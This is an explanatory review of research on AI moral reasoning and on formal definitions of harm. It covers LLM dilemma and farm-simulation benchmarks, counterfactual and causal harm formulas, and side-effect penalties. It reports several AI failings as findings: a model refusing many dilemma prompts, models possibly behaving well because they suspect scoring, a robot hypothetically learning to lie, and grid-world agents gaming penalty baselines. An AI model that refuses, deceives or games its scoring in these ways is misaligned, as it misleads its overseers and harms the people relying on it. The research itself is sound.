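Researchers have started to put parts of this programme into practice. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) checks whether a model keeps identifying the same moral features when morally irrelevant details change. This avoids using another language model to mark the answers, which would be circular if nobody knew whether the marker was competent. But a model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* challenges each step in a model's argument, on the assumption that mere imitation of reasoning will fail under questioning.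 That may be too hopeful, since a model that has read many arguments could also imitate a good defence.

The evidence on how well models reason is mixed. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found in *Discerning What Matters* that models generally did better than ordinary people on standard moral stories. But when the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did worse than people. A robot in a hospital corridor also has to pick out the relevant facts from irrelevant details.

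*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) re-examines MoReBench, a test that scores models' moral reasoning against rubrics written by people. It argues that low scores partly reflect how many considerations a moral problem can involve. Some of the rubrics also departed from the instructions for writing them. The paper concludes that models reason about morality much better than researchers had believed. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the best models almost always give a more sensible answer than most people would. Even if both are right about the quality of the answers, they don't settle whether the models understand those answers or would act on them.

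### Weighing harms or avoiding them

A model can look moral just by avoiding anything that resembles harm. Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, tested whether models can also weigh one harm against another. They wrote 90 dilemmas in six groups of 15, including medical cases, resource shortages, and choices between humans, animals and robots. Each dilemma lists the possible actions, their consequences, and what will happen if the model does nothing.

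Ten models answered the dilemmas with and without a ranked list of rules to follow. One list, called Utility, ranks minimising harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. Another, called Dual-Process, ranks a ban on directly harming humans above minimising the number of humans harmed, then repeats this pair of rules for animals and robots. Each list has a longer version that includes the agent's own safety.

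The score is a weighted average of how well the model satisfies each rule. The lowest rule has a weight of 1, and the weights of the others come from this formula:

weight of a rule = (sum of the weights below it + 1) / *β*

Here *β* is the smallest change in a rule's score that counts. With two rules and *β* = 0.1, the top rule has a weight of 20. Improving its score by 0.1 adds 2 to the weighted sum, which is more than the lower rule can add.

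This lets a model score highly on Dual-Process just by avoiding direct harm. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the model pushes a large man in front of it. A model that never pushes him scores 1 on the ban, so even if it scored 0 on minimising deaths, its overall score would be 20/21, or about 0.95. When given no list, nine of the ten models scored highest under Dual-Process, and Singh and colleagues infer that the models put avoiding direct harm first by default. But they warn against comparing scores on different lists, so this is weak evidence.

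A comparison of four dilemmas is more convincing. In each, the model could sacrifice one person to save five, and under the Utility list it should. When this required pulling a lever to divert the trolley, all ten models did it in over 90% of runs. When it required pushing the man, nine of the ten did nothing in more than half of runs. Hardly any models would throw a person out of an overcrowded lifeboat or kill a healthy patient for his organs. The models could evidently act on the difference between one death and five, but they usually didn't when the action looked like killing.

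Singh and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid text that resembles harm. But people also distinguish pulling a lever from pushing a man, and many would say that a surgeon who refuses to kill a patient for his organs understands morality well. Refusing to follow the Utility list is therefore not always a moral failure. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which language models favoured inaction and tended to answer "no" even when two questions described logically identical situations. This is stronger evidence of mere habit, because no moral theory makes the right action depend on the wording of the question.

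Singh and colleagues also counted how often a list corrected a model's choice. The models chose the best action under the list without seeing it in 24% to 28% of cases. In another 47% to 60%, they switched to that action after seeing the list. In the remaining 14% to 27%, they chose wrongly both times. In one failure unrelated to excessive caution, Command-R 7B, which had been told to put humans first, chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four robots, reasoning that the robots could rescue people later.

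Refusing to answer does not avoid harm either. One model, gpt-oss-20b, refused 19% of all prompts and 29% of the medical ones, and each refusal counts as doing nothing in the test. If the hospital robot had already parked its trolley across the fire door, refusing to decide would leave the trolley there. All ten models were small or medium-sized, with roughly 4 to 26 billion parameters, and Singh and colleagues caution that the most advanced models may behave differently.

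### Paying to spare an animal

CORDA has models choose between actions whose harms it spells out. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), the harm is an unmentioned side effect of a job. A language model directs two tractors bringing in corn on a simulated farm. Whenever an animal is in the way, the program stops the tractor and offers three options. The model can drive over the animal, which uses no extra fuel, swerve around it, which usually uses 2 units, or take a much longer route that avoids the pasture. A fresh copy of the model makes each decision, with no memory of earlier ones.

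The pasture also contains rocks, and hitting one uses up 10 units of fuel and dents the tractor. All nine models avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so they could work the controls and take fuel losses into account. Any model that drove over a pig therefore chose to do so.

The researchers gave the models two briefings, both of which said that their crew would be scored on crops delivered and teamwork. The moral briefing added a third criterion, whether the driver behaved as a moral agent, but did not define "moral". Neither briefing mentioned animals. Each model worked 30 shifts under each briefing. The table shows how often each model drove over an animal in its path and, for the moral briefing, how many of its crew's six crops it harvested per shift.

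| Model | Animals hit, moral briefing | Animals hit, neutral briefing | Crops, moral briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.4% | 91.0% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | not comparable | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 4.3 |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% | 5.0 |
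| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 5.3 |

The moral criterion made a large difference to most models, but almost none to the last two, which cannot reason in text before answering. Under the moral briefing, Claude Haiku 4.5 hit 94.3% of animals with its reasoning switched off and 4.5% with it on, while GPT-5-mini hit 60.9% and 5.4%. Under the neutral briefing, reasoning barely helped. Reasoning seems to have let the models apply an instruction to be moral to the animal in front of them, but not to have produced concern for the animal when there was no such instruction.

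Models that reasoned more were not reliably kinder than those that reasoned less. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned at the greatest length, but Gemini hit 16 times as large a share of the animals it met as DeepSeek did.

The effect of the moral criterion was also fragile. The briefings included four short points about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals. When Brazilek and colleagues removed them, Sonnet 5's rate fell from about 18% to 3% and Gemini's from 39% to 4%. Adding irrelevant text of the same length had no effect, so the briefing's length was not the cause. With the four points included, Gemini more often reasoned like a driver following the machine's rules.

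The amount of fuel needed to swerve had a smaller effect. Sonnet 5 hit about 17% of animals when swerving used 1 unit of fuel and 39% when it used 8, while GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% when swerving used the most fuel. But no model ran out of fuel, and Terra brought in the most corn while killing only three animals in 30 shifts. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether an agent will accept a small loss to avoid harm, but a poor one of whether it would give up much of its harvest.

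The models also applied their morality unevenly. All of them hit wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models spared farm animals partly because they were property. Yet all the models also took corn from a neighbour's field, and the moral briefing did not noticeably reduce this. The program paused to prompt the models about each animal but never about the theft, so they may have applied their morality mainly to choices that were pointed out to them.

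Models may have spared animals because they guessed that the researchers were counting deaths. When Brazilek and colleagues told Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 that their treatment of animals affected their score, both hit fewer than 1% of the animals. Telling them only that they were being evaluated reduced Sonnet 5's hit rate from 19% to 10% and had no clear effect on Haiku 4.5. This suggests that most models had not guessed the purpose of the test, but the results don't show that they cared about the animals. Under the moral briefing, models typically reasoned about what a moral agent would do, which they might do either out of concern for the animal or to raise their score.

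Under the moral briefing, Haiku 4.5 called the pig a living creature and judged that sparing it was worth 2 units of fuel. Under the neutral briefing, it called the same pig "just an obstacle" and drove on. Its training was the same both times, so it still had the information that pigs are alive, but under the neutral briefing that information did not affect its choice. Yoshida and Man's agents behaved similarly when they could see a partner's hunger but had no stake in it.

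Training with a moral reward might make the connection more durable than one line in a briefing would. Without such training, a hospital robot that relied on a language model would have the same weakness as the tractors. Its instructions would mostly concern lifts, doors and delivery times, and a sentence about behaving morally could have much less effect among them.

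## Defining when an action has caused harm

A hospital robot that loses 100 points whenever a patient falls near it will lose points for some falls it had nothing to do with, such as when a frail patient trips over her own slippers while the robot stands by the wall. Similarly, a patient may die after treatment because it failed to stop the disease or because it killed him. The death is equally bad either way, but the doctor has harmed him only in the second case. A definition of harm therefore has to specify which connection between an act and an outcome counts, how to measure a person's well-being, and which alternative to compare with what happened.

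### Worse off than otherwise

According to the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) call this the most widely accepted definition and turn it into a formula.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, since no patient both takes a drug and goes without it. But one can calculate it from a structural causal model. The model has an equation for each variable, which gives its value from its causes, and background variables for whatever the equations leave unexplained, such as a patient's genes. One keeps the background variables as they were, replaces the agent's action with another, and solves the equations again.

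Suppose a patient falls if the floor is wet, or if she is unsteady and the robot brushes past her. She falls on a dry floor as the robot brushes past, so according to the model she must be unsteady. Without the robot, she would have stayed on her feet on the same dry floor, so the robot harmed her. If the floor had been wet, she would have fallen anyway, and on this account the robot would not have harmed her.

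In simplified form, the formula for the harm done by an action *a* that led to outcome *y* is:

harm(*a*, *y*) = sum over *y′* of *P*(*y′* | *a*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*y′*) − *U*(*y*))

Here *y′* is an outcome that a default action might have produced instead, and *P*(*y′* | *a*, *y*) is its probability given what actually happened. *U* is the person's utility, a measure of how well off she is. The "max" leaves out cases in which the default would have been no better for her. The formula for benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped. Average benefit minus average harm equals the action's gain in expected utility over the default.

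### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover in total (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. An agent that looks only at recovery rates cannot choose between them.

The causal model has three independent background factors. Half of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Under treatment 1, a patient dies only if he is resistant and not robust, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Under treatment 2, he dies only if he is allergic. The table shows what happens to 100 patients.

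| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

If recovery has a utility of 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Treatment 2 saves ten more patients than treatment 1 but kills ten who would have lived.

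The 10% figure depends on the allergy being equally common among robust patients and the rest. If only patients who would have died anyway were allergic, treatment 2 would harm nobody. If only robust patients were allergic, the 20% of patients it kills would all have recovered untreated. The recovery rate would be 80% in all three cases.

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from the utility:

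*V* = *U* − *λ* × harm

With any positive *λ*, the agent prefers treatment 1, but it can still accept harm for a large enough benefit. If an improved treatment 2 cured 90% and killed 10%, its expected harm would be 0.05 under the same assumptions. The agent would choose the improved treatment if 0.9 − 0.05*λ* were greater than 0.8, which is true when *λ* is below 2.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, however risk-averse it is. It treats market fluctuations as if it had caused them, and prefers to shrink or cancel the investment. A harm-averse assistant compares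 each option with leaving the investment alone, so it can recognise that adding $10 does no harm. But it makes the trade only if *λ* is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20 because the expected gain is so large, which exposes Alice to enormous losses.

Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to a published model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and a *λ* of 100 reduced it to 17.3 mg. A somewhat lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while giving up 2% of the average improvement. That reduction is small in absolute terms, because with the paper's formula and parameters the expected harm at 19.3 mg works out at about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10.

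### Why records of outcomes are not enough

Richens and colleagues also prove that, for any objective that ignores counterfactuals, there is some environment in which an agent can maximise the objective by acting in a needlessly harmful way, even after retraining there. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and does less expected harm. An objective ignores counterfactuals if it is the average of a score that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome. Most of the rewards in the earlier sections are of this kind, and so is a score learned from people's feedback.

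The theorem assumes that outcomes matter to the person affected. More exactly, it requires a default action and two others whose possible utilities overlap, so that none of the three is certain to turn out better than another. It also assumes that the way actions lead to outcomes in the environment can change.

Adding a third treatment to the first two shows how the proof works. Treatment 3 also has an 80% recovery rate, but out of every 100 patients in any hospital, it kills 10 who would have recovered untreated. In one hospital, only patients who would have died anyway are allergic to treatment 2, so it harms nobody and is better than treatment 3. In another, only patients who would have recovered untreated are allergic to treatment 2, so it harms all 20 patients it kills out of every 100, and treatment 3 is better. Each treatment has the same recovery rate in both hospitals, so an objective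 that ignores counterfactuals ranks the treatments the same way in both and allows needless harm in at least one.

The theorem shows that such environments exist, not that agents are likely to meet them. An agent with the harm penalty chooses correctly in both hospitals only because Richens and colleagues assume that it has the right causal model of each. If it had only the records of treatments and recoveries, it could not tell the hospitals apart either. Autopsies would help it identify deaths from an allergic reaction, but would not show whether those patients would have survived the disease.

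### Counting people or weighing their losses

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) object that the counterfactual definition can rank treatments in a circle. They give an invented example that compares three options for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill. They rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes and their ranks |
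|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop lesser drug resistance (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two thirds would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched whenever a new option helped at least as many patients as it harmed could keep cycling through the three options forever.

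The circle arises because this rule counts a loss of one rank the same as a loss of four, and changes the comparison at each step. Richens and colleagues' formula weighs each loss by its size and, if the default stays fixed, compares every option with that default. Suppose the ranks measure utility and a patient's outcomes under different options are independent. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics make 42% of patients worse off by two ranks each, for an expected harm of 0.83. Weak antibiotics make 69% worse off by one rank each, for an expected harm of 0.69. Because each option has a single number, the options cannot form a circle.

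Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare only the average utility of each option, which avoids circles and requires no unobservable counterfactuals. However, this comparison gives the two treatments in Richens and colleagues' example the same score, so it misses the distinction that the counterfactual definition was meant to capture.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm in two ways. The harm rate is the proportion of people who do worse under an action that is better on average, and the harm value is the expected loss. The paper concentrates on the rate, which has the drawback of counting a slight headache as much as a death.

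### Causing someone to fall below a default

The counterfactual account, which compares an outcome with what would have happened otherwise, can also miss real harms. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack and a cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so on this account the heart attack did not harm him. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another can. In a military version, a drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it.

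Beckers and colleagues solve the problem with a theory of actual causation. An action causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different without the action while certain other facts stayed the same. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we keep that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

Their definition of harm has two main conditions:

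- The person's utility is below a default level.
- The agent's action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default here is a level of welfare rather than an action, and it separates harming someone from failing to benefit him. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them. Batman has not harmed him, though, because Robin's default is to have no clubs. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default could include them. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Omissions can be harms because, in causal models, the absence of an action can be a cause like any other, as when someone promises to water a neighbour's plants and does not.

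The verdict also depends on which actions the model includes. In one example, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, and Bob, the self-driving car's driver, needs 10 seconds to take control. The car steers into a safety fence instead, injuring him much less than the collision would have. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob claims he would have escaped unhurt if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him.

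Richens and colleagues can handle these cases too, but they use a default action and sometimes leave out particular causal paths. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. Richens and colleagues ignore the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, and find that Alice harmed Bob. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to choose the answer.

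Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition counts some harmless actions as harmful. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning. One enemy sniper will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If one imagines a rescue while holding fixed the fact that the first sniper did not shoot, the soldier lives. The officer's choice therefore counts as a harm, even though no choice could have saved the soldier.

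The rival definition also has trouble with the two treatments. When the model includes both treatments and no treatment, a patient who dies under one treatment counts as harmed if any alternative would have saved him. Treatment 1 then harms the 16% of patients who die under it but would have survived treatment 2. Treatment 2 also harms 16%, since four fifths of the patients it kills would have survived treatment 1. Leaving treatment 2 out of the model would clear treatment 1 of harm, but a doctor who has both treatments available might find the omission hard to justify.

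### An agent that learns to avoid blame

Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, built a causal definition of this kind into a learning agent's reward. The agent, a camper called Albert, earns 10 points for camping at a safe site and 20 for camping at an unsafe one. The unsafe site is easier to reach, but his campfire there will burn down the forest. He loses 100 points if the forest burns. A pyromaniac will eventually burn it down if Albert doesn't, so the total is −90 for safe camping and −80 for unsafe camping. An agent that maximises this total learns to start the fire itself.

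Herlau's method changes the penalty for the fire. The designer supplies a causal diagram of the agent's action, the pyromaniac's action and the fire, and the agent learns which of these events it can influence. When the forest burns, the program works out the fire's actual causes. Herlau uses an older version of the theory, which also lets us suppose that the pyromaniac did nothing. Under that supposition, the unsafe campfire determines whether the forest burns, so it counts as a cause even if the pyromaniac also started a fire.

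For each cause, the program estimates how far the agent hastened it:

blame = 1 − (expected time until the cause occurs) / (longest expected time the agent could have achieved)

If the agent could have put off an unsafe campfire for 50 steps but lit it after one, its blame is 1 − 1/50 = 0.98. If the agent can't affect when the pyromaniac strikes, the two times are equal and its blame for his fire is 0. The agent then loses 100 points times its highest blame for any of the causes.

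The formula uses times instead of probabilities, which would mislead the agent. The episode ends when the forest burns, so an agent that burns it first never observes the pyromaniac's fire and might appear to have prevented it. The program also stores the longest time the agent could have achieved. An agent therefore remains to blame for a reckless act even if its later actions are faultless, unless it makes the situation safe again.

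Herlau trained 50 agents with this method and 50 with ordinary reinforcement learning, in an environment where the pyromaniac had a 10% chance of striking at each step. In tests, the ordinary agents camped unsafely and so averaged −80.0 points, while the agents trained with this method camped safely and averaged −90.0 on the original scoring. The agent's estimated blame was 0.989 for the unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire. In a version where the agent's actions did not always work, its estimated blame for the unsafe campfire fell to 0.741, but it still learned to camp safely.

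The agent gives up 10 points and the forest burns anyway. On the counterfactual account, the unsafe campfire does no harm beyond destroying the forest sooner, so the agent has learned to avoid blame rather than to make anyone better off. In a different setting, where Albert could delay the pyromaniac by calling the police, failing to call would increase his blame for the pyromaniac's fire. The formula has no default that would separate starting a fire from failing to prevent one. Herlau tested it only in this small environment and does not claim that morality consists only of avoiding blame.

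### People who would not otherwise exist

The non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, is a difficulty for any definition that compares how a person fares with how she might have fared. It arises when the person would not have existed if the agent had acted differently.

A fertility clinic's scheduling program might book a woman's treatment for March, while she is taking a drug that damages embryos, instead of waiting until May. If her son then has a painful condition but a life well worth living, he is not worse off than he would have been, because in May she would have conceived a different child from a different egg. On the counterfactual account, the program has therefore not harmed him. Richens and colleagues' formula would need a number for his welfare in a world where he doesn't exist, and it is unclear what that number should be.

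One solution is to give up the comparison. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman holds that anyone who causes a person pain, disease or disability harms that person, which implies that the program harmed the son. Richens and colleagues object that some harms do not leave people in a bad state. For example, a thief who steals half of a lottery winner's money harms her, even though she still has a lot of money.

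Beckers and colleagues' default level helps only partly. A designer could set it at good health, so the son would fall below it. But their definition also requires that some alternative would have led to a better outcome for him, and if the clinic had waited, there would have been no outcome for him. Another reply is that the program harmed nobody but still acted wrongly, because it could have brought about a healthier child's life instead. If that is right, a minimal morality that consists only of not harming others would not identify this wrong.

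### Choosing the baseline

A more common difficulty is that the same behaviour can be harmful or harmless depending on the baseline it is compared with. Richens and colleagues describe a doctor who does not give a patient the treatment that clinical guidelines require, and a passer-by with no duty of care who also does nothing. The doctor's baseline is giving the treatment. Of every 100 patients, 30 die untreated but would have recovered with treatment, so the doctor's expected harm is 0.3. The passer-by's baseline is no treatment, so his expected harm is 0.

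Beckers and colleagues object that measuring harm against a default action can miss real harm. If a doctor gives the drug that the guidelines recommend and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction, comparing the doctor's action with the guidelines shows no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that any action is harmless compared with itself, and that to find the drug's effect, one should compare it with no treatment.

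Both teams see the freedom to choose a default as an advantage, because it shows where people disagree. For example, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by ending the patient's life may be disagreeing about which default is right. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, concluded instead that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved notions should replace it.

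A formula that shows where people disagree is useful to a court, but a robot has to act before anyone has settled the disagreement. Its designers must therefore choose a default in advance, and a convenient choice can excuse many bad outcomes. If the hospital's older robots always used the busy corridor and the designers make that the default, route A does no harm by definition, even though the robot knocks down a patient on one trip in five. Measures of side effects also need a baseline.

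### What has to come from outside the data

Records of actions and outcomes can at best set an upper limit on harm. The share of patients who die with treatment but would have recovered without it cannot exceed the share who die with treatment, or the share who recover without it. For both treatments in the example, that limit is 20%. Richens and colleagues suggest using such a limit when the causal model is unknown, which is safe but can be too cautious. With a *λ* of 2, the agent would score treatment 1 at 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and no treatment at 0.5, so it would withhold a treatment that harms nobody.

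A causal model can do better, but it rests on assumptions that no trial can fully test. Simulations are an exception, because a programmer can rerun the same situation with the same chance events and a different action, which gives an answer for the simulated world. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) extends the theory of actual causation to other kinds of model, but these must still specify what would have happened otherwise.

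*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines expected harm relative to an AI's internal model, so mistakes in the model carry over to its judgements of harm. If the hospital robot's model contains no fires, the expected harm of blocking the fire door is zero.

A definition of harm also needs a source for its measure of welfare. Sawant and Stensrud show that changing the utilities of the six tuberculosis outcomes, without changing their order, can produce any ranking of the three options. With one set of utilities, strong antibiotics average 6 out of 10, weak antibiotics 5 and no treatment about 4.2. With another set, for the same patients and outcomes, no treatment averages about 6.7, weak antibiotics 5.8 and strong antibiotics 5.

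Data from more patients would make the estimated frequencies more accurate, but would not determine how much worse death is than drug resistance, or whether to compare a treatment with no treatment or with the best available treatment.

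## Harms that are not directly obvious

Even if a hospital settles on a definition of harm, a baseline and a measure of welfare, its robot could still fail to detect harm it causes. Learning from consequences works best for harms that happen often, soon after the action, and to somebody who reacts. Many serious harms lack at least one of these features.

### Why learners miss harms

Some harms are rare. Blocking the fire door on route B has no visible effect on 9,999 trips out of 10,000.

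Other harms happen after the agent has left. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) imagine an agent that opens the door of a house and sets off for a shop. The wind then blows in and knocks over a vase, but nothing the agent observes connects the vase with the door.

A harm can also be spread over so many people that nobody loses enough to complain. Suppose the hospital robot holds a lift for 20 seconds on each delivery while six people wait. At 200 deliveries a day, people lose 400 minutes in total. Under the weights used earlier, that is as bad as four falls a day, if everybody's minutes count equally.

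Some actions hurt no one at the time but remove an option that someone may want later. Krakovna and her co-authors use a small test world in which an agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest path leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner.

The victim of a deception or a breach of privacy may never find out. If a nervous patient asks about her surgeon, the robot could calm her by falsely claiming that he has never lost a patient. If the robot learned from her reactions, it would learn to lie again.

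Harm can also depend on what other people do later. *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, an essay on AI safety, describes a hypothetical person who asks a future language model for a fusion generator that is cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The design works, and he shares the plans online without thinking to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. It could, and other people will eventually realise this.

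### Waiting for a fire

If the chance of a fire is 1 in 10,000 on each trip, the chance of seeing none in *n* trips is

*P*(no fire) = (1 − 0.0001)^*n*

About nine out of ten robots that used route B for 1,000 deliveries would see no fires. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a robot would need about 30,000 deliveries, which would take four years at 20 a day. On average, there would be three fires and 30 deaths in that many deliveries.

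A record without fires is also weak evidence of safety. After *n* trips without a fire, the chance of one on each trip could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 trips that is 3 in 1,000, or an expected loss of 300 minutes per trip. The robot would need about 150,000 trips without a fire to establish that the chance is below 1 in 50,000, the level at which route B becomes the better choice. An agent that only averages its past rewards ignores this uncertainty and treats the expected loss as zero.

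A robot that knows what fire doors are for can work out the danger of leaving a trolley in front of one by combining separate facts. It can learn on any ordinary day that trolleys stay where it leaves them and that people cannot get through a blocked door. It can learn from records of many buildings over many years that buildings sometimes catch fire and that people then escape through fire doors. It can combine these facts even if nobody has ever seen a fire behind a blocked door in this hospital. A robot that learns only by trial and error cannot learn of the danger until a fire breaks out while a trolley is blocking the door.

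Knowing what the door is for also helps the robot generalise, since a laundry basket would block it just as a trolley would. But this knowledge comes from disasters that people have already suffered and recorded, so it helps much less with new dangers.

### A danger the user never asks about

The fusion generator is an example of a new danger, but the language model in the story can recognise it. The model would have described the danger if the user had asked about bombs. Unlike a robot whose world model contains no fires, it has the relevant information but does not use it, because the user asked only for a generator.

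The essay argues that limiting an AI to actions that people can undo would not solve the problem, because sharing information can't be undone and an AI that shares none is almost useless. Relying on users to ask the right questions would not work either, because AI is most valuable for problems too complicated for its users to understand. Users would also have to remember the vital questions every time, whereas a safeguard built into the system has to be designed correctly only once. If users forget a vital question once in every 1,000 dangerous requests, there is about a 95% chance that somebody will forget within 3,000 such requests.

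One reader of the essay objected that accident rates seem to have fallen over the last few centuries as people learned to handle dangerous technology, so mistakes might keep getting rarer fast enough to limit their total number. Another thought the story was about the spread of dangerous technology and had little to do with whether an AI has the right values. That seems right about the later bomb-makers, but an adviser who knew that a garage appliance doubled as a nuclear weapon and did not mention it would be missing something basic.

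Another comment gives a reason to expect that a model that imitates human writers would not mention the generator's danger. Suppose 99% of the people who invented such a generator would notice the danger and publish nothing, while the other 1% would miss it and publish the design. A model asked to continue an article about building the generator would then imitate the 1%.

One commenter suggested that a system should help only when it believes the user understands the consequences of his request. In the story, the system would discuss the bomb with the user before handing over the design. This would help a careless user, but it would not stop a malicious one, who would already understand the consequences. The system would also have to look for dangers before it could explain them.

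### Penalising changes in general

Designers cannot list every harm in advance, so some researchers penalise side effects in general, meaning changes that the task neither required nor mentioned. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward as

reward = *r*(task) − *β* × *d*(*s*, *s′*)

Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is a baseline state, and *d* measures how far apart they are. The weight *β* should be high enough that the agent will not break a vase to save a few seconds, but low enough that it will still break eggs to make an omelette.

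The choice of baseline can create bad incentives of its own, which the team demonstrated in small grid worlds.

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world when the agent started | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent earns its reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then puts it back to be broken |
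| The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | The agent pays no penalty for damage that appears later |

The last of these is called the stepwise baseline. Researchers try to account for the effects it misses by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing more, both with and without its latest action. This works for an agent that puts a vase on a belt, but not for the open door. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

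Doing nothing is also a poor standard of comparison when inaction is dangerous. A self-driving car that did nothing on a winding road would crash, so spilling a passenger's coffee would not count as damage by comparison.

### Relative reachability

Earlier researchers had measured damage by whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. This measure gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and her co-authors instead compare how many states the agent can still reach. Let *R*(*x*, *y*) be a number between 0 and 1 that shows how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*. Relative reachability defines the damage as

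*d*(*s*, *s′*) = average over all states *y* of max(0, *R*(*s′*, *y*) − *R*(*s*, *y*))

In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the agent can reach a state and 0 if it cannot. Suppose the agent could reach all 50 states of a small world from the baseline. If pushing the box into a corner leaves 20 within reach, *d* is 30/50 = 0.6. If pushing it sideways leaves 45, *d* is 5/50 = 0.1, so the agent has a reason to push the box sideways.

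In the box test, agents with the older measure pushed the box into the corner whatever the baseline was, while agents with relative reachability nearly always avoided doing so. However, calculating relative reachability exactly means comparing every pair of states, which is practical only in tiny worlds. The measure also gives every state the same weight. The researchers suggest that people's feedback could supply different weights, since people care far more about some states than others.

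### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method that replaces the states with a set of extra goals. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer gives the agent some auxiliary reward functions. The agent is not supposed to pursue them, but it pays a penalty when an action changes how well it could pursue them:

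penalty = sum over *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|

*R*(AUP) = *R*(task) − *λ* × penalty / scale

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could expect to receive from auxiliary reward *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The scale is the total it could expect to receive from all the auxiliary rewards if it did nothing at this step. If this total is 15, and pushing the box into the corner lowers it by 3 without raising the amount expected from any auxiliary reward, then a *λ* of 0.67 gives a penalty of 0.67 × 3/15, or about 0.13.

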